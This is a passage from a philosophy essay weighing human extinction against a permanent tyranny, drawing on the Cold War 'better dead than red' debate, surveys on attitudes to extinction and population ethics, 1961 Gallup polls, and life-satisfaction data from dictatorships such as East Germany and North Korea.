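Perfectionism like Hurka's also gives a strange result for people who have changed biologically. Mogensen's example is the Eloi, the small and simple-minded descendants of humanity in H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine*. On this view, if the Eloi lack our higher faculties by nature, they haven't failed to develop them, so nothing has gone wrong. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, and it would be at least as hard to believe about subjects a regime had bred to obey.

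### The Cold War dispute

In the late 1950s and early 1960s, intellectuals publicly debated whether to risk nuclear war to keep the Soviet Union from dominating the world. Worldview's 1958 editorial *The Quick and the Dead* quotes the writer Irving Kristol asking whether it is ever possible that "no world should be preferable to some worlds". The editors answered that it never is. They argued that a person may choose death only so that others can live, and that in a thousand years it would not seem to matter much which superpower had won. The last point was sensible for a rivalry between two states, but a permanent tyranny would still matter in a thousand years to everyone living under it.

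The philosopher Bertrand Russell made the best-known case for survival in *Has Man a Future?* (1961). He wrote that even if communism was as bad as its worst enemies believed, later generations could improve it, since people had eventually reformed or ended the dreadful tyrannies of the past. He also objected to anti-communists who quoted Patrick Henry's "Give me Liberty, or give me Death". Henry's death might have helped to free America, but a nuclear war could not produce liberty for anyone. This second argument also applies to a permanent dystopia. Extinction would free nobody, so it can be better only if unfreedom is bad in itself or the subjects' lives are bad enough.

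Russell's chief opponent was the American philosopher Sidney Hook. In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell recalled that Hook thought Russian rule of the world so dreadful that human extinction would be better. Russell had replied with the example of Genghis Khan and Kublai Khan, who were a generation apart, "but one horrible, the other admirable". He admitted that Hook could have found plenty of opposite cases and that his own appeal to hope "was not a logical argument".

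Hook (1962) made a case for resistance that does not depend on the ranking Russell attributed to him. He called the choice between nuclear war and surrender absurd, since the balance of terror was keeping the peace. He also warned that surrender might not bring survival, because the West could end up "both Red and Dead" if the communist powers later fought each other. Hook also thought it dogmatic to predict that a nuclear war would destroy all life.

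In the symposium *The Cold War and the West* (1962), Hook argued against people who would accept survival at any moral cost. He rejected the idea that right and wrong lose their meaning unless somebody survives, which he compared to permitting any bestial conduct in the rush for the lifeboats once all hands seem lost. He also said that if survival on any terms was the aim, those who died resisting Hitler could ask why anyone had expected them to fight. These are good reasons to think that people may not do just anything to stay alive, but they don't show that an empty world is better than an unfree one, because those who died fighting Hitler left other people to live in freedom.

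The political theorist Hannah Arendt (1962) made much the same point in rejecting both "better dead than red" and "better red than dead." She wrote that risking one's own life for one's country and for posterity is very different from risking the existence of the species. She traced the preference for death to an ancient belief that slaves are not human and that people who lose their freedom lose their nature. She did not think any of her contemporaries could honestly say they believed this. That was a strong reply in 1962, but genetic engineering might one day let a regime take away its subjects' human nature, as the ancients thought slavery did.

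The German philosopher Karl Jaspers came closest to the idea of a permanent dystopia. In a passage from *The Question of German Guilt*, reproduced in Printculture's *Spoken in 1945*, he imagined a dictatorship taking over the English-speaking world from within, after which "there would no longer be an outside, nor a liberation". He still believed that man "cannot be forever enslaved", but thought this a very distant comfort. Hook also worried that a government with a monopoly of nuclear weapons could order any community to hand over its resisters or be destroyed.

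By 1958 Jaspers was treating totalitarian rule and nuclear annihilation as equal dangers. Bousquet (2024), in *Nuclear existentialism*, reports that Jaspers refused to accept surrender as a way to avoid nuclear war, because he thought a life without freedom was not truly human. This position is close to saying that nothing else has value without freedom, and Arendt's objection about slaves applies to it. Jaspers also saw willingness to sacrifice one's life as the foundation of true humanity. Bousquet contrasts this with an argument by Hans Morgenthau, who admired Jaspers's book, that nuclear war would make sacrifice meaningless by destroying the society that might benefit from it or remember it.

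Arendt doubted that people who said "better dead than red" or "better red than dead" meant it. In *On Revolution* (1963), she wrote that the former privately expected civilisation to survive the war, and the latter expected that freedom would not "vanish from the earth forever". If she was right, hardly anyone in the dispute was comparing extinction with permanent tyranny, a choice that rules out both hopes.

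The Cold War also differed from that choice because Soviet rule could end, and it did in 1991, thirty years after Russell's book. That bears out his hope about the Soviet Union, but a permanent regime would, by definition, not give later generations the chance he was relying on.

Nuclear war also risked extinction without making it certain. Suppose that resistance carries a probability p of extinction and otherwise secures the free future, at +50 per life, so its expected value is 50 × (1 − p). If surrender means a permanent dystopia at +1.5, resistance is better at any risk below 97%, even though extinction is the worst of the three outcomes. If the regime instead has an even chance of falling at the start, surrender is worth 25.75, and resistance is better only if the risk is below 48.5%. So a person could have supported Hook's policy while thinking extinction worse than permanent tyranny,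 or Russell's while thinking extinction better.

### Ranking and permission

Russell distinguished between thinking one outcome better than another and having the right to bring it about. *Distinguished Dissenter*, a Harvard Crimson profile of Russell, quotes him conceding in 1959 that the view that "No World is better than a Communist world" is difficult to refute by abstract argument. But he thought people who held this view should question their right to impose it on those who disagreed by killing them all. In *Has Man a Future?* he added that innumerable people in India and Africa wished only to be left alone, and that democracy would surely require their consent.

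The process of going extinct can be judged separately from the state of being extinct. David Benatar believes that it would be better if there were no more people, but he accepts extinction only if it comes about because people stop having children, and rejects any form that involves killing. The subjects of a dystopia might therefore be morally permitted to stop having children. If they chose this freely, they would violate nobody's rights, although a regime that needed subjects might not let them choose.

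Rights may not settle the most extreme cases, because many people who believe in rights also think that a large enough catastrophe can override them, and a trillion lives at −30 would be a very large one. In those cases, the better objection to destroying humanity is that the decision could be mistaken. Anyone trying to prevent a permanent dystopia this way would probably have to act before the regime had full control, when nobody could be sure how cruel it would be or whether it would last. Even a small chance of liberation, or a different theory of value, can reverse the ranking of the two outcomes, and extinction would leave nobody to correct the mistake.

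People who think extinction is the worse outcome are likewise not entitled to impose a permanent tyranny on everyone else for the sake of safety. Arendt saw how trying to prevent nuclear war might lead to such a tyranny. *Peur de la bombe atomique ou peur des Enfers ?* (Bouvier, 2024) quotes her warning, in a discussion of Jaspers, that a world without separate sovereign states would have federated police forces instead of armies. After what people had seen of modern police states, she was not optimistic about this.

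## Surveys and data on life under unfree rule

Psychologists have asked thousands of people how bad human extinction would be, but they do not seem to have asked anyone to compare it with a permanent dystopia. The nearest evidence comes from experiments about extinction alone and from Cold War polls about nuclear war and communist rule. Public opinion cannot settle which outcome is better, since most people could be wrong. But arguments in population ethics often depend on which conclusions philosophers find hard to believe, and surveys can show whether the public agrees.

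### How bad people think extinction would be

Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater than the difference between the two wars. He thought the opposite, because only the second war ends humanity's future.

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested his guess on 2,507 people from the British public, the American public and students. They replaced the wars with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the share killed from 99% to 80%, so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted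 those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Different participants read different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to think about the long-term consequences. A "utopia" version told them that humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression unless it died out. The last column of the table covers a separate group of 71 people who called reducing existential risk their most important cause.

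| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra information | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit guessed right about the public. This seems to be partly because people focus on the deaths, since the British share doubled in the sterility version, where nobody died. The American share also rose in that version, but not by enough to rule out chance.

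The utopia result is the most relevant to a dystopia. Both the reminder and the utopia version draw attention to the future, but only the utopia version describes it as wonderful. The share was higher with the utopia version than with the reminder, by 26 points in Britain and 27 points in the United States. The quality of the future may not explain the whole increase, because the utopia text also described a very long future as certain rather than possible and mentioned that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Still, in a separate survey of 183 Americans, Schubert and colleagues found that the better people expected the future to be, the worse they thought extinction was, with a correlation of 0.51.

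No version of the experiment described a future worse than the present, so the results don't show whether people would prefer extinction to a permanent dystopia. It is natural to infer that if a better future makes extinction worse, a bad enough future should make it less bad, and perhaps preferable to survival. But someone might think extinction especially terrible when it prevents a utopia and still want humanity to carry on under a tyrant. The share of people who find extinction uniquely bad wouldn't answer the question either, because it reflects how they compare the sizes of two differences between outcomes, not how they rank the outcomes themselves. That share could fall to zero while everyone still ranked extinction last. A direct test would describe survivors living under a permanent dystopia and ask people to rank that outcome against extinction.

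When given no extra information in the ranking task, 44 of the 257 British participants and 34 of the 99 Oxford students gave an unexpected ranking. Some of them may have thought extinction better than a catastrophe that left a fifth of humanity alive. Their views would be interesting here, but they did not go on to the second question.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, asked two American samples and one Chinese sample, 579 people in total, whether extinction within the next 100 years would be good, bad or neither. Between 66% and 70% of each sample answered "bad", 7% to 9% "good", and the rest "neither". The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly for calling it bad were the loss of all human progress, the failure to protect future generations and the pain of those who die. A permanent dystopia would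 avoid the mass death, but it might end progress, and it would fail future generations in a different way. So people who are sure extinction is bad could still disagree about which outcome is worse.

Many people also seem to care about how long humanity lasts, whatever the total amount of happiness. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues compared a population of one million people at a time for 300,000 years with one billion at a time for 300 years. Total population and total happiness were the same in both cases, and participants preferred the longer history. This fits Frick's idea that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake, and is some evidence that people would see value in survival under a dystopia. The comparison did not test how much of that value would remain if the regime were cruel.

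*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. On average, they thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones, which counts against the asymmetry as a description of common opinion. But participants also thought that a population needs more happy people than unhappy people to be good overall. In a pilot, the researchers asked 172 people how many happy people a new world would need if it also contained ten who generally suffer, and the median answer was 1,000. By that standard, nobody should create the dystopia in the earlier example, which has nine drab lives for every wretched one.

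This preference was weaker in the main experiments than in the pilot. Participants in the main experiments also judged that adding suffering people to an even more miserable world improves it by raising the average, a view few philosophers would accept. They gave more weight to total welfare when Caviola and colleagues prompted them to reflect. First reactions to invented populations are therefore an unreliable guide to what people would think about a dystopia after considering it carefully.

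Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?* announced an anonymous survey of roughly 50 questions that the philosopher Émile Torres helped design, but Torres does not seem to have published the results. Readers' comments suggest that the results would be hard to interpret. For example, one item stated that a world without humanity would be good, all things considered, and a reader pointed out that this could mean either that such a world is good in itself or that it is better than a world with people in it.

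### The polls of 1961

In October 1961, two months after the Berlin Wall went up, Gallup asked Americans whether they would fight an all-out nuclear war or live under communist rule if they had to choose. Goldberg, in a thesis on American opinion during the Berlin crisis, reports that 81% chose war and 6% chose communist rule. According to Time, 31% of Britons chose communism, 21% chose nuclear war and 48% refused to answer. Among those who chose, 93% of Americans preferred war and 60% of Britons preferred communism.

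The two polls may not have used the same question. Time gives the British wording as "Would you rather be Red than dead?" and calls it loaded. But *Fallout Shelters*, a set of course notes on a book by the historian Kenneth Rose, quotes Rose as writing that Gallup put the American question to both countries. The difference could matter a great deal, because the American question offers a fight, which a brave person might survive or even win, rather than the slogan's certain death. Neither wording mentions human extinction or says that communist rule would be permanent.

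Patriotism must also have affected the American answers. In *The Polls*, Smith records that 86% of Americans gave Russia an unfavourable rating in December 1956. *The Shadow Of Death*, a chapter on the Cuban missile crisis, cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who called the period the "heroic" phase in American attitudes to nuclear war, when many people did not think the likely destruction ruled one out. Telling a pollster in those years that you would rather live under communism was close to admitting disloyalty, while respondents could choose war without having to act on their answer. Goldberg notes that in September 1961 only 7% of Americans had made any plans to protect their homes from nuclear attack.

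Many of those who chose war probably expected to survive it. Lyons reports in *The Gallup Brain* that in a poll taken several months after the Cuban crisis, 5% of Americans rated their chances of surviving an all-out nuclear war as very good and another 37% as even. In Britain, only 3% had thought their chances good. The questions and dates differ, but the gap is large enough to explain part of the national difference. Gizmodo describes another survey from the period in which most Americans believed the country could rebuild after a nuclear war, although fewer were sure they would want to go on living if their friends and neighbours were dead.

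These figures support Arendt's suspicion that few people who said "better dead than red" meant it. The 81% is therefore weak evidence that Americans preferred extinction to tyranny, let alone to permanent tyranny. The British result is not much better evidence for the opposite ranking, because nearly half of those asked would not choose, and some who chose "Red" may have hoped, as Russell did, that communism would soften.

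### Life satisfaction in dictatorships

Data on real dictatorships bear on how good or bad the lives in a dystopia would be. The best-known international figures come from the *World Happiness Report*, in which people rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best possible. Democracies tend to score higher than dictatorships, but they also tend to be richer, healthier and less corrupt, so the difference does not show how much political freedom itself adds.

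One exception is the United Arab Emirates, which has ranked close to Britain and the United States in recent years even though its residents cannot vote out their rulers. However, the great majority of those residents are foreigners, most of whom chose to move there and can in principle go home, whereas nobody could leave a global dystopia.

The German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey, began interviewing East Germans in June 1990, before reunification. By then the Wall had been open for seven months and East Germans had voted in a free election, so even the earliest answers do not describe life under the regime. East Germans were less satisfied than West Germans, but their average was above the midpoint of a scale from 0 to 10. Their satisfaction then fell as unemployment rose, and recovered later in the decade. These later answers mix the effects of freedom with those of lost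 jobs and higher incomes, so the survey does not show that dictatorship was tolerable or that freedom was a disappointment.

Refugees from North Korea can describe life under a regime much closer to Orwell's. Clinical studies in South Korea have found high rates of depression and post-traumatic stress among them, but these may come from life in North Korea, a dangerous escape, often through China, or the difficulty of starting again in a very different society. The refugees are also not a representative sample of North Koreans, since most are women and most come from the provinces near the Chinese border. People who were content had less reason to leave, which biases refugees' accounts toward a bleaker picture of the average life. The absence of accounts from people who died in the camps or the famine biases the picture in the opposite direction.

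People who still live under a dictatorship may be afraid to answer surveys honestly, so researchers sometimes use a list experiment. They give half of the participants a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list with one sensitive statement added. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. The difference between the two groups' averages gives an estimate of the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, without revealing any individual's view of it. In China, this method has produced much lower estimates of support for the government than direct questions have. People may be more honest about their own happiness than about their rulers, but a regime that treated unhappiness as dissent would make both answers unreliable. Even honest answers would not settle the case of the contented dystopia, because its subjects might sincerely put themselves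 at 10.

Even honest scores would not show whether a life is worth living, because researchers have not agreed where the neutral level falls on the ladder. Suppose the subjects of a regime average 4. If 5 is neutral, their lives are worth −1 on average, and extinction is better on the total view. If 2 is neutral, their lives are worth +2 on average, and the dystopia is better.

*Is There a Predominance of Suffering?* shows how much depends on such choices. It takes the finding by Caviola and colleagues that people give more weight to suffering than to happiness, applies it to the life evaluations in the *World Happiness Report*, and gets a negative total for the present world. But if the present world, with all its free and prosperous countries, already counts as worse than an empty one, the method cannot show what would be especially bad about a permanent dystopia. It also applies a judgment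 about happy and suffering people to ladder scores, and a person who answers 4 may not think of their life as one of suffering.

The ladder also measures extreme misery poorly, and in the earlier example the verdict depended on the wretched tenth of the population. The lowest score is 0, so if 3 is neutral and every step counts equally, the worst life is only three steps below neutral and the best is seven above. A prisoner under torture and a lonely pensioner could both answer 0. For a cruel regime, the number of people in prisons and camps, and how they are treated, would be more informative than the national average.

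Past dictatorships also differed from a permanent one, and it is hard to know whether to adjust the figures up or down to account for this. Their rulers needed workers, soldiers and informers, which gave them some reason to keep most people fed and cooperative. A ruler whose machines did all this work would lose that reason, but could also be rich enough to be generous. East Germans could compare their lives with those they saw on West German television, and some could hope to get out. Under a permanent world regime, people might be more satisfied because they had no other country to compare theirs with, or less satisfied because they had no hope of getting out.
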